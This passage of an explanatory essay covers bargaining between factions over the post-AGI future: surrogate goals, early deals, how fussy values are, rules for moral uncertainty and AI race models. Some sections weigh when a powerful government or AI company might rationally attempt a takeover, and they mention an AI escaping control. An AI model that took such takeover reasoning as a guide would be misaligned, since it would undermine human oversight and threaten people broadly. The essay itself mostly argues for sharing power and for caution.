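The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would require the same resources from the threatener, and tested whether agents built on language models responded to both in the same way. Simply instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the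 fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

For rival factions, surrogate goals would make failed threats harmless, and those are the threats that could ruin the future. They wouldn't stop extortion, since Bob may still lose the market. They also work only if Alice believes the agent really has the surrogate goal, and the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

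### Signing before we are wise enough

Early deals also carry the risk that people will bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most were struggling with extremely high inflation and knew little about share markets, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became enormously rich. Forethought fears that something similar could happen with claims to stars.

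Forethought worries that people might make foolish bets, not merely that they might lose. For example, a person might sign away distant resources, thinking they would never want them, and later think of many good uses for them. Such mistakes would be especially hard to repair if AI had taken over most work and people could no longer earn back what they had lost.

Forethought suggests letting people make such deals only if they pass a demanding test of understanding. It also suggests that courts, or an AI model that both parties accept, could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. Allowing cancellation seems sensible for individuals, but it could be dangerous between great powers, because a country about to win would have a strong incentive to claim that it had made a mistake.

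A limit on how much anyone can stake looks more robust. Forethought mentions 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources as an example. If the United States and China adopted the same limit and each had an even chance of winning, the winner would keep 9,000 units and give the loser 1,000. Each country's certainty equivalent would rise from 100 units without a deal to 3,000 with logarithmic values, and from 2,550 to 4,000 with square-root values. An even split would be worth 5,000 in both cases, so the limited deal provides more than half of the benefit of an even split. It also lets the countries leave most of the future undecided until they know more.

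Countries could also make a deal for a fixed period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove, and this may have made agreement possible. But a country that grew much stronger before the review would get better terms, so countries might race to be the stronger one by then. Forethought's last safeguard is to restrict what owners may do with the resources they gain, for example by forbidding weapons or serious harm to others. These restrictions would also rule out many of the worst threats.

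Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post that summarises Forethought's essay, proposed agreements that wouldn't divide resources. One suggested that the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence that aims at what is good. Another replied that if the two countries would cooperate that closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe. Such a pause would also ease the conflict between signing early and thinking carefully. The surplus from a deal shrinks as the countries learn who is going to win, and they learn much less about that while neither is racing.

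## Values for which a divided future is worth little

A fair, well-timed and properly enforced deal can still leave a faction with almost nothing it wanted if the faction sees little value in a future that others partly control. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most plausible values are very hard to satisfy. Some hard-to-satisfy values are still compatible with compromise, because a faction can be particular about how it uses its own galaxies without needing all of them or minding what happens in the rest.

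### What makes values fussy

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, calls values *fussy* if only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and *easygoing* if a wide range does. It scores futures on a scale where human extinction is 0 and a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A *mostly-great* future scores at least 0.5, and a *eutopia* at least 0.9. Values count as fussy if a mostly-great future would be very unlikely (under 1%, say) even if humanity survived, assuming people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

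The scores are based on gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. If a faction thinks its rival's victory would be no better or worse than extinction, it should therefore prefer a divided future to a fair lottery for control whenever the divided future scores more than 0.5.

A "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most of us would rather have this for certain than flip a coin between extinction and something even better. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that judgement intuitive but think it is probably mistaken. Such a society could be making a terrible error that nobody in it noticed. It might own digital minds that ought to be free, or design people for bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too. If every extra happy life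 makes the world better, it might also be far too small.

If a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, one flaw can ruin it. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures reach even half that value.

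*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that this model leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. The objection is fair and matters later for factions that would be horrified by what their neighbours did.

### Dividing the galaxies or dividing the decisions

The product of the five factors describes how well people use resources, not how value grows with the amount they have. A faction that gets all five right in half the galaxies still achieves half of the possible value. It would do much worse if it and its rival shared a single society and divided the decisions.

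Suppose the future's value is the product of five factors, one for each issue. One faction is right about all five, and a factor falls from 1 to 0.2 wherever the other faction gets its way. If they divide the galaxies equally, the future is worth 0.50, nearly all of it from the first faction's half. If they share one society and the second faction decides two of the five issues, every galaxy is worth 0.2², or 0.04. If they meet halfway on every issue, each factor is 0.6 and every galaxy is worth 0.08. Ordinary politics often lets each party have its way on the issues it cares about most, but under values like these, that would lose most of the future's value.

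In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an August 2025 forum discussion of the essay, Moorhouse made the related point that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. Separate territories help in this way because they keep each faction's good and bad decisions together.

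The advice changes if each faction is right about different issues. Then neither victory nor a separate territory would achieve much, and the two sides would do best to learn from each other.

### Three ways to value half of everything

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, *linear values* are fussy in two ways. They require nearly all available resources, since an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also require people to use those resources for almost exactly the right thing. If value adds up region by region, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for aeons, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

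People who hold these values expect nearly every other arrangement to fall far short of the best one. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he meant it literally, and human memories are weak evidence about what other kinds of mind could feel. Their stronger argument is that there are astronomically many ways to use a galaxy, so it would be surprising if many of them were nearly as good as the best.

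None of this makes half the galaxies worth less than half to a linear faction. It can do the right thing with its own half, and its neighbour's mistakes don't affect that half. So v(1/2), the value of an even split, is still 0.5, the same as a fair lottery.

Under *convex values*, half the matter in the universe is worth less than half as much as all of it. For Tomasik's agent with quadratic values, it is worth only a quarter as much. Even two factions that both wanted the largest possible happy mind should pool their resources rather than divide the universe, because two half-sized minds would together be worth only half as much as one big one.

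A faction could also have a project that needs a threshold share of all resources, such as 60%, and is worthless with less. If both sides have such projects, an even split is worth nothing to either. But each would be completely satisfied with 60%, so they could draw lots for the larger share and let the loser keep 40% for other purposes. If each project needed only half of the resources, an even split would satisfy both.

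MacAskill and Moorhouse call convex views "ultra-fanatical" because such views would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. They mostly set these views aside in a footnote and hope others will examine them in more depth. They acknowledge that a larger civilisation might get more from each galaxy through specialisation and trade, though neighbours could share those benefits without a common ruler.

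The third type is *values that demand purity*. Suppose a faction wants a universe in which nobody anywhere worships a false god. If its rival keeps a single galaxy and builds temples there, the whole future is spoiled by the faction's standards. Controlling 99% of the universe is then worth as little to the faction as controlling 50%.

| Values | Even split | 90% share | Fair lottery for control |
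|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Convex (square) | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Purity | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The lottery is better than an even split in every row except the first. A 90% share would satisfy the convex faction well and the threshold faction completely, but if two such factions are evenly matched, only one can get it.

A purist needs a promise about how its rival will behave rather than a larger share. The rival may give up little by agreeing if it doesn't care much about the activity the purist objects to. Tomasik compares computations that contain suffering to pollution. People who object to them could give up some stars and planets, and in return others would use methods that need slightly more resources but don't cause suffering.

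Tomasik also imagines a robotics company that trains its robots with a very effective but painful algorithm. Lawmakers agree to allow the algorithm only when the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. Someone who cares how many robots suffer would see this as a large improvement, but a purist would not, since some robots still suffer.

### When the neighbours do something terrible

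If value has a ceiling, more good things hardly matter beyond some point. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that whether this avoids fussiness depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so half of humanity's resources would still provide almost exactly half of what humanity could add.

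If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes and is low enough, one solar system might get most of the way to it. Half the galaxies would then be as good as all of them, provided nothing bad happened in the other half.

Bad things can be counted in two ways. They can be subtracted from the good things before the ceiling is applied, or the good and the bad can be limited separately and then added. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second method more natural, but it makes the view extremely fussy. Suppose that the happy society of a single star system gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and that bad things count as heavily as good ones. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, it would contain a star system's worth of them. That would take it at least halfway to the floor, so even with the good things at their ceiling,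 the total could not exceed 0.5.

The risk that a rival would misuse even a little of the future is a weaker reason to refuse to share it than it seems, because defeat would let the rival misuse all of it. Suppose that good things are worth at most 1 and bad things at worst −1, that half the resources are enough to reach either limit, and that the rival would fill everything it controls with bad things. An even split is then worth 1 − 1, or 0, and so is a fair lottery, which gives an even chance of 1 or −1. If the rival would instead do only 0.5 of harm, whether it controlled half the resources or all of them, the split is worth 0.5 and the lottery only 0.25.

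The lottery is better if bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones and the first few cause most of the harm. With a floor of −10 instead of −1, and a rival that did its worst, the split would be worth −9 and the lottery −4.5. If there is no floor, and each bad thing is as terrible as the last, the expected harm is the same either way, since the split guarantees half of the bad things and the lottery gives an even chance of all of them. The split is then better again, because it guarantees enough resources to come close to the ceiling on good things, while the lottery gives only an even chance of getting those resources.

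A faction that hates what its rival would do has a reason to gamble on winning everything only if letting the rival control part of the future is nearly as bad as letting it control all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it implausible that there is any meaningful floor on how bad the world can be, because near the floor one would have to accept any amount of extra suffering in exchange for a little more happiness. If they are right, most people who worry about their neighbours' cruelty should still prefer to split the future and try to negotiate limits on the cruelty. The religious purist is harder to answer, because one false temple may be as bad to them as a billion.

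### Serving two sets of values at once

Factions can also blend their values in one society, as in the earlier example of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even though the best use of those resources according to either view is mostly worthless according to the other. For example, people who value wisdom may see no worth in a blissful mind that understands nothing, while those who value bliss may think the same of a joyless sage.

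Hybrid goods can make compromise worthwhile for convex factions. A split gives each faction 0.25 of the value of its ideal, while a lottery gives each an expected 0.5. If both could accept a single enormous mind that blended their ideals, each would benefit from its full size, so it would beat the lottery if each thought it more than half as good as its own ideal. Blending doesn't help purists who object to the mixture itself.

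Groups that want different things can each do well without combining them. One group might want habitable rocky planets, and another might want the most beautiful parts of the cosmos preserved. Some people might care most about our own solar system or about getting resources soon, while others don't mind where or when they get theirs. Groups may also differ in how willing they are to accept a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

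Views that agree about what matters can have the least to offer each other, because they want the same resources. Annie and Bob, for example, worship different gods, but both want planets for temples and people to fill them. If Annie wants as many people as possible to worship her god, half the planets are worth half as much to her as all of them. But if she thinks any worship of Bob's god defiles creation, splitting the planets is worth nothing to her.

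A secular version may be more likely. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's galaxies have almost no value. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain from trade in cases like this. But the two sides lose nothing by dividing the galaxies, so even a bitter disagreement gives them no reason to fight.

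Linear factions may have another way to gain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who want some things that only they value, such as simulations of themselves, and some things that everybody values, which Forethought calls "consensium". Everyone benefits from consensium no matter who provides it, so each person may be tempted to use their resources for private projects and leave consensium to others.

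Suppose ten factions each control a tenth of all resources. A faction that spends its share on its private project gets 0.1 of the value it would get from spending everything on that project. If all ten instead fund a common good that each finds 30% as valuable per unit as its own project, each gets 0.3. For this deal to beat private spending, the common good has to be more than a tenth as valuable as a private project when there are ten factions, and more than half as valuable when there are two. A lottery in which one of the ten wins all the resources would be worth only 0.1 to each, so the deal is much better than the lottery, whereas under linear values a split and a lottery usually tie. The deal requires factions to have shared goals as well as private ones, and Forethought isn't sure that they will.

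### Which values can do well through trade

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if some people held the correct values and had some power. The answer depends on whether value has an upper limit low enough to matter, how bad things affect a future's value, and whether anyone carries out threats.

| Correct values | If some threats are carried out | If threats are prevented |
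|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on good minus bad; bads not very heavy | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on good minus bad; bads very heavy | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good and bad limited separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear; bads not very heavy | Uncertain, probably not | Unlikely |
| Linear; bads very heavy | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The third row looks too optimistic for the case where nobody makes threats. If harm amounting to one part in 10²² can keep a future from being mostly great, factions could easily cause that much for ordinary reasons. For example, deep ecologists would fill some of their galaxies with wild animals because they love wilderness, and an animal welfarist would count those animals' suffering as a very large bad.

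The rows for linear values are discouraging for anyone who thinks the correct values are probably linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that people with linear values of any kind will outnumber those with the right altruistic motives by roughly ten to one. If so, people with the correct view might control about a tenth of the distant galaxies and achieve about a tenth of the possible value.

If people with the correct values hold a tenth of the power, a compromise might achieve only about a tenth of the possible value. That would be far from a mostly great future, but a contest is unlikely to do better. There is no apparent reason why people with the correct values would be more likely to win by force, so they could expect about a tenth at best from fighting too.

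*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that trade matters only if some people, but not everyone, hold the correct views, and those people have significant power. Its author thinks this may be unlikely. Still, if nobody with power held the correct views, victory for any existing faction wouldn't help either.

### Not knowing which kind of values are correct

A faction may be unsure whether the correct values are linear or have a low ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse give equal weight to one linear view and two views with ceilings. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the other two. Its average value is 0.53, so it is slightly better than a coin flip between the best future and extinction.

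But that average assumes that the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this can't be right. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who made this assumption would have responded by giving the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of a fixed size. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods that treat more as being at stake on the linear view. If 25% more were at stake on it than on each of the others, the coin flip would beat the common-sense utopia.

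This argument counts against settling for a small future, but not against dividing a large one. Half the galaxies are worth 0.5 on the linear view and nearly 1 on a view with a low ceiling, if the neighbours do nothing terrible. However the faction weights these two views, the average can't fall below 0.5, so an even split is at least as good as a fair lottery. A faction would have to give a lot of weight to convex or purist values to prefer the lottery. If it divided its confidence between quadratic values and values with a low ceiling, on a common scale, it would prefer the lottery only if the quadratic values had more than two thirds of the weight.

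### Reasons to think good futures are easier to reach

In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility undermines the case for working on it. If so many things have to go right that we expect one ten-billionth of the possible value, making the future ten times better still leaves it at one billionth. He thinks there is much more to gain in worlds where wealth, clearer thinking and better bargaining lead people to get things right. The priority there, in his view, is preventing disruptions such as a permanent, whimsical dictatorship. MacAskill replied that Shulman's argument would hold if a hundred factors had to go right, but perhaps not if only five did, since a society might already have got all but one of them right. Shulman's worry about dictatorship is also a reason to avoid a contest that could produce one.

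Another commenter proposed multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. On this view, half the galaxies could be almost as good as all of them. If bads are instead subtracted from goods before a ceiling is applied, adding one happy star system to a finely balanced universe can turn it from worthless to mostly great. MacAskill agreed that the proposal avoids this odd result. But he noted that it becomes linear in practice unless it counts only humanity's contribution, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look good on average. The commenter still thought linear values were more likely.

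A reader of the LessWrong version of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested that many disputes over resources would be minor. Simulating a mind takes a lot of computing power, but simulating its surroundings takes relatively little, so each mind could have its own world. This would help people who disagree about scenery or ways of life. It would do less for people who disagree about which minds should exist, and nothing for those who can't bear what happens in someone else's world.

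Moorhouse listed some easygoing positions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* and called them "not totally doomed". Some people need only their own "neck of the woods" to be as they want it, as long as the rest of the future contains nothing they find morally repugnant. Others have wishes that everyone else could satisfy by giving up very little. The second group could be exacting about every detail of their own region and still do very well with a small share, but the first would need a deal that also limited what everyone else could do.

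## Near-certainty of being right or of winning

A faction might agree that most groups should compromise and still consider itself an exception. It might be almost sure that its values are correct, or so far ahead that nobody could stop it from winning.

### The case for taking control

If only a narrow range of futures is worth much, and other people will never come to aim for it, a faction can secure a good future only by controlling it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects this conclusion, but the essay's reasons for doubting that people will converge on the same values are also the best support for that conclusion.

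People today mostly agree about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied wishes matter can both support curing a disease. Once technology has cured the diseases, the first might want to create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any wishes, and the second would see little value in that.

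People also conform because they can be penalised for disagreeing openly. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on it, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their views may move far apart as they reflect more, just as walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

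Superintelligent advisers might not bring people back together, since people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. Wealth might not make people much more altruistic either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion their wealth would earn annually at a 5% return.

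But a faction that accepts all this should also doubt itself, because if there are moral facts that most people would miss, it has probably missed them too. The case for control is stronger if the correct values depend on who is asking, but it then supports a bid for power by one person, not by a faction. Members of the same party or nation would, like everyone else, come to hold different values on reflection. If a thousand of them shared power equally after a victory and ended up with a thousand different sets of linear values, each would get only a thousandth of what they wanted.

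### One decision-maker or many

In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought's William MacAskill raises another argument for concentrated power as an objection to his own advice to spread power widely. The argument uses the earlier model of five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If different groups decide the five issues independently, the product of the factors averages only 1/32.

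Now suppose that one person decides everything and does equally well on every issue. All five factors are then the same number, U, and the future is worth U⁵. To find its average, we take the area under the curve u⁵ between 0 and 1:

∫₀¹ u⁵ du = 1/6

The single decision-maker does more than five times as well on average, despite doing no better on any one issue.

The difference comes from the one ruler in ten who scores above 0.9 on all five issues. These rulers supply nearly half of the average value. Five independent groups would all score above 0.9 in only one of 100,000 futures. The ruler keeps the advantage unless they score about 28% lower than the groups on every issue.

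MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but thinks it needs more investigation before anyone acts on it, because centralised power has a terrible record. The model leaves out some likely reasons for that record. It treats the ruler as a random draw from the same pool as everyone else, but a struggle for total power may favour ruthless people. It also assumes that someone who is right about one issue is right about all of them. A ruler could easily be right about animals and wrong about digital minds, and if the ruler's five scores were independent, there would be no gain from having a single ruler.

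The argument doesn't require one ruler for the whole universe. Suppose ten factions each control a tenth of the galaxies and decide all five issues there for themselves. If each faction's scores on those issues are perfectly correlated and values are linear, the average is still 1/6, and the whole future is much less likely to be worthless. A single decision-maker has an advantage only on issues that one territory can't settle for itself, such as whether to release an AI system that might escape everyone's control.

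### What an ordinary person could gain

*Convergence and Compromise* also replies directly to people who think they should seek power for themselves. The reply depends on how many people would converge under good conditions, where converging means both recognising the correct moral view and wanting to act on it. Forethought distinguishes three scenarios:

- No convergence: beings with different preferences almost never converge.
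- Human convergence: humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs don't converge with humans.
- Broad convergence: a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the other two scenarios are more likely than human convergence, which many people expect. If the target is narrow, shared human preferences aren't specific enough to lead everyone to it. Something about the world would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it could lead aliens and AIs there too. The same reasoning counts against the idea that only one's compatriots or fellow believers will converge, which is roughly what a faction would have to believe to justify seizing power together.

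If there is no convergence, seeking power makes sense, but an ordinary person can't achieve much that way. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if you had all of it. You devote your life to gaining power and end up with a hundred times as much. The future is now a millionth as good as it could have been, so you have added about a millionth of the possible value.

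Under broad convergence, you can build on what other people are already likely to achieve. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the possible value on average. Increasing the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or a millionth of the possible value. Increasing the 10% by a millionth of the possible value adds 0.8 of a millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devotes their life to the problem can do more than either of these increases.

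This comparison assumes that equal fractions of the possible value matter equally in both scenarios. MacAskill cares less about what happens if there is no convergence, because he expects his values would then end up closer to today's common sense, though the essay calls this reason much more debatable. Someone with such values might be content with a modest share and have little need for control.

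### An actor who is already powerful

The essay makes an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power, as a government or AI company close to a decisive strategic advantage may be able to do. Suppose it holds 1% of the world's power, and the future is again on course to achieve ten times that fraction of the possible value, or 10%. If it multiplied its power a hundredfold, it would control everything, and the value achieved would rise from 10% to 100%. That gain of 90% is roughly 900,000 times the ordinary person's gain.

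A powerful actor can also accomplish more by cooperating. Suppose that under broad convergence it could raise the value of a surviving future from 10% to 20% of what is possible. With an 80% chance of survival, that adds 0.08 to the expected value. The actor has to weigh this against what it would gain from a takeover if there were no convergence.

| What a takeover attempt would involve | Seek control if the chance of no convergence is above |
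|---|---|
| Certain success, and no harm under broad convergence | 8% |
| 50% chance of success, and failure costs the actor everything | 17% |
| As above, and it halves the future's value under broad convergence | 23% |

The table's numbers are invented, and it ignores human convergence, but an actor could easily think the chance of no convergence was above all three thresholds. The calculation that should discourage an ordinary person from seeking power is therefore much less reassuring about a government with a commanding lead.

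The table compares seizing control with cooperative work, but a deal might be better than both. For a linear faction, a share equal to its odds of winning is at least as good as fighting, even if the factions never converge. But the surplus from a deal shrinks as the odds become lopsided, and a faction that is certain to win gains nothing from its rivals' promise not to fight. Doubt about its own values could still give it a reason to share, though with linear values it would have to be less than 50% sure that it was right.

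### Giving each moral theory a share

A winner that was unsure which moral view was correct would need a rule for acting under that uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length defence of one such rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, which the earlier break-even calculations used.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner choosing between giving to a malaria charity and giving to close relatives. On an impartial view, giving to the charity is worth 1,000 and giving to the relatives 10. On a view that gives special weight to family, the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. The lottery winner has 40% confidence in the impartial view and 60% in the family view. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the relatives' is 40, so the money should go to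 the charity even though the family view is more likely to be correct.

Taking high stakes seriously is often sensible, and people wear seatbelts even though they don't expect to crash. But because the rule gives weight to high stakes, it can let an unlikely theory decide everything, as when Ava preferred certain victory to an even split despite being 90% sure that the faction was wrong. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine someone called Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. Because there are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion for every human, she still devotes almost all of her time and money to reducing insect suffering.

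Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore an alternative in which the theories bargain with one another. They use a version of Nash's rule that takes account of confidence. If you give one theory probability p and another 1 − p, you choose the option that maximises:

(first theory's gain)^p × (second theory's gain)^(1 − p)

Each gain is measured from a disagreement point. When the bargainers are theories in one person's head, talks can't really break down, so this point has to be stipulated. One option is to use the worst available outcome for each theory. Suppose a winner is 90% confident in one linear theory and 10% confident in another, and either theory would get nothing without a deal. The product is largest when the first theory gets 90% of the resources and the second gets 10%. If the two theories' stakes were equal, maximising expected choiceworthiness would give everything to the first.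 A tenth of the reachable galaxies is about two billion, so the choice of rule matters even to someone who is 90% sure.

But the bargaining approach is indifferent between that split and a lottery that gives the first theory a 90% chance of everything and the second a 10% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a weakness, because people who want to divide a charitable budget between causes aren't usually just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. This indifference also means that bargaining between linear theories gives a faction no reason to prefer a split to a harmless contest with the same odds.

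Another difficulty is that the result can depend on whether you make decisions separately or together. In one of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to spend $1 million on local homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her confidence equally between a utilitarian theory, on which the choice about money matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters much more. Under the bargaining approach, if Jenny considers the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should spend the money on reducing extinction risk and not kill anyone, which has a value of 9 out of a possible 10 on each theory.

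A faction that settled one issue at a time could make the same mistake with much more at stake. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to offer a small minority something. (In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the imaginary delegates don't know that.)

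Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that includes vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. The view with the highest probability favours the pie, and the linguine is most likely to be permissible. But Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

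A theory doesn't get more delegates if it implies that more is at stake, so this approach resists fanaticism. But it can make choices inconsistent. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord point out that the problem disappears if the parliament makes all its decisions at once, but nobody could do that calculation.

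In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose treating each theory as the owner of a share of your resources equal to your confidence in it. Two theories trade only when both would gain. Suppose Jane is 60% confident that deworming pills do five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% confident of the reverse. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives all her money to deworming, but under the proposal she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

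A faction can share resources between theories without sharing them with its rivals. If it has no confidence at all in its rivals' values, it could follow any of these methods and still leave them nothing. Even if it took those values seriously, it could plan to win everything first and then divide the galaxies itself. That plan works only if the faction still wants to carry it out after winning.

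### Doubting your future self

*How to Make the Future Better* gives reasons to doubt that people who gain power will use it as they now intend. They may be too weak-willed to resist using it for themselves. The future might lose little value if they want a palace, or even a private galaxy, but a great deal if they want endless copies of themselves. Power can also damage their judgement by surrounding them with people who never disagree. In the five-factor model, if a ruler's judgement became 10% worse on every issue, the future would lose 41% of its value.

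Forethought's next reason is that gaining power may change what people want. They may lose interest in their old ideals or adopt a different ideology. Even if they were disciplined and well informed, they could then use their victory for something they would once have opposed, which by their original values would amount to another faction winning.

They may also have been mistaken about their motives from the start. MacAskill suggests that evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed they would use power well and then used it for themselves, because sincerity helped them gain power. If so, feeling sincere is weak evidence that you would keep your promises.

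Suppose a faction is certain to win and 90% sure that its values are correct. It thinks that any one of these three dangers would make its victory worthless, and that it has an 80% chance of escaping each. If the dangers are independent, the chance that victory would serve the correct values falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 46%.

A smaller share of power is not completely safe either. Leaders who are wrong about their own motives could waste half the galaxies as easily as all of them. But a rival's criticism and competition may make them less likely to lose their judgement or forget their ideals. If each side under an even split faces only the danger of mistaken motives, the split is worth 0.57 with square-root values and 0.40 with linear ones.

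A faction with square-root values would prefer victory (worth 0.90) to an even split (0.71) if these dangers didn't exist, but given the dangers it should prefer the split (0.57) to victory (0.46). A faction with linear values should still prefer to take everything unless it thinks its chance of escaping each danger is below about 75%. Self-doubt is therefore a much stronger reason to share if total power corrupts people more than partial power does.

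Handing power to someone who seems more responsible doesn't remove the problem, since a faction can misjudge other people too. MacAskill recommends gaining influence in ways that work better for those who are right, such as public argument, and building systems that distribute power. But he warns that well-meaning people can easily trust bad actors too much. If a faction stands aside and its rival takes everything, the rival faces the same three dangers and may have worried about them less.

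## Models of a race for decisive AI advantage

Even a faction with excellent values and judgement can ruin the future while trying to win. The earlier calculations treated the fraction of value that a contest destroys as fixed. In a race to build advanced AI, the factions largely choose that fraction, because they can build faster by taking less care. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing a very capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing a safe one, and a race leaves less time and money for safety research. If the winner loses control of its AI, the AI may use the future's resources for something nobody wanted, leaving the winner with as little as everyone else.

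A faction that cuts corners on safety gets all the benefit of its better odds of winning, while everyone shares the danger. Each faction may therefore take risks that leave all of them worse off.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem in a few lines of algebra, and many later models build on it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

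Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as two factions with wholly opposed aims would.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams with µ = 1 know nobody's capability, not even their own, and choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance that its AI fails rises by 0.01, an expected loss of 0.005. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety until s × e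 falls to one half. With an enmity of 1, both teams settle at s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With an enmity of 0.5, neither team ever benefits from cutting safety, and the risk is zero.

For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams with an enmity of 1 would face an 80% risk. A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than recklessness.

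The results change if teams know more:

| What the two teams know | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
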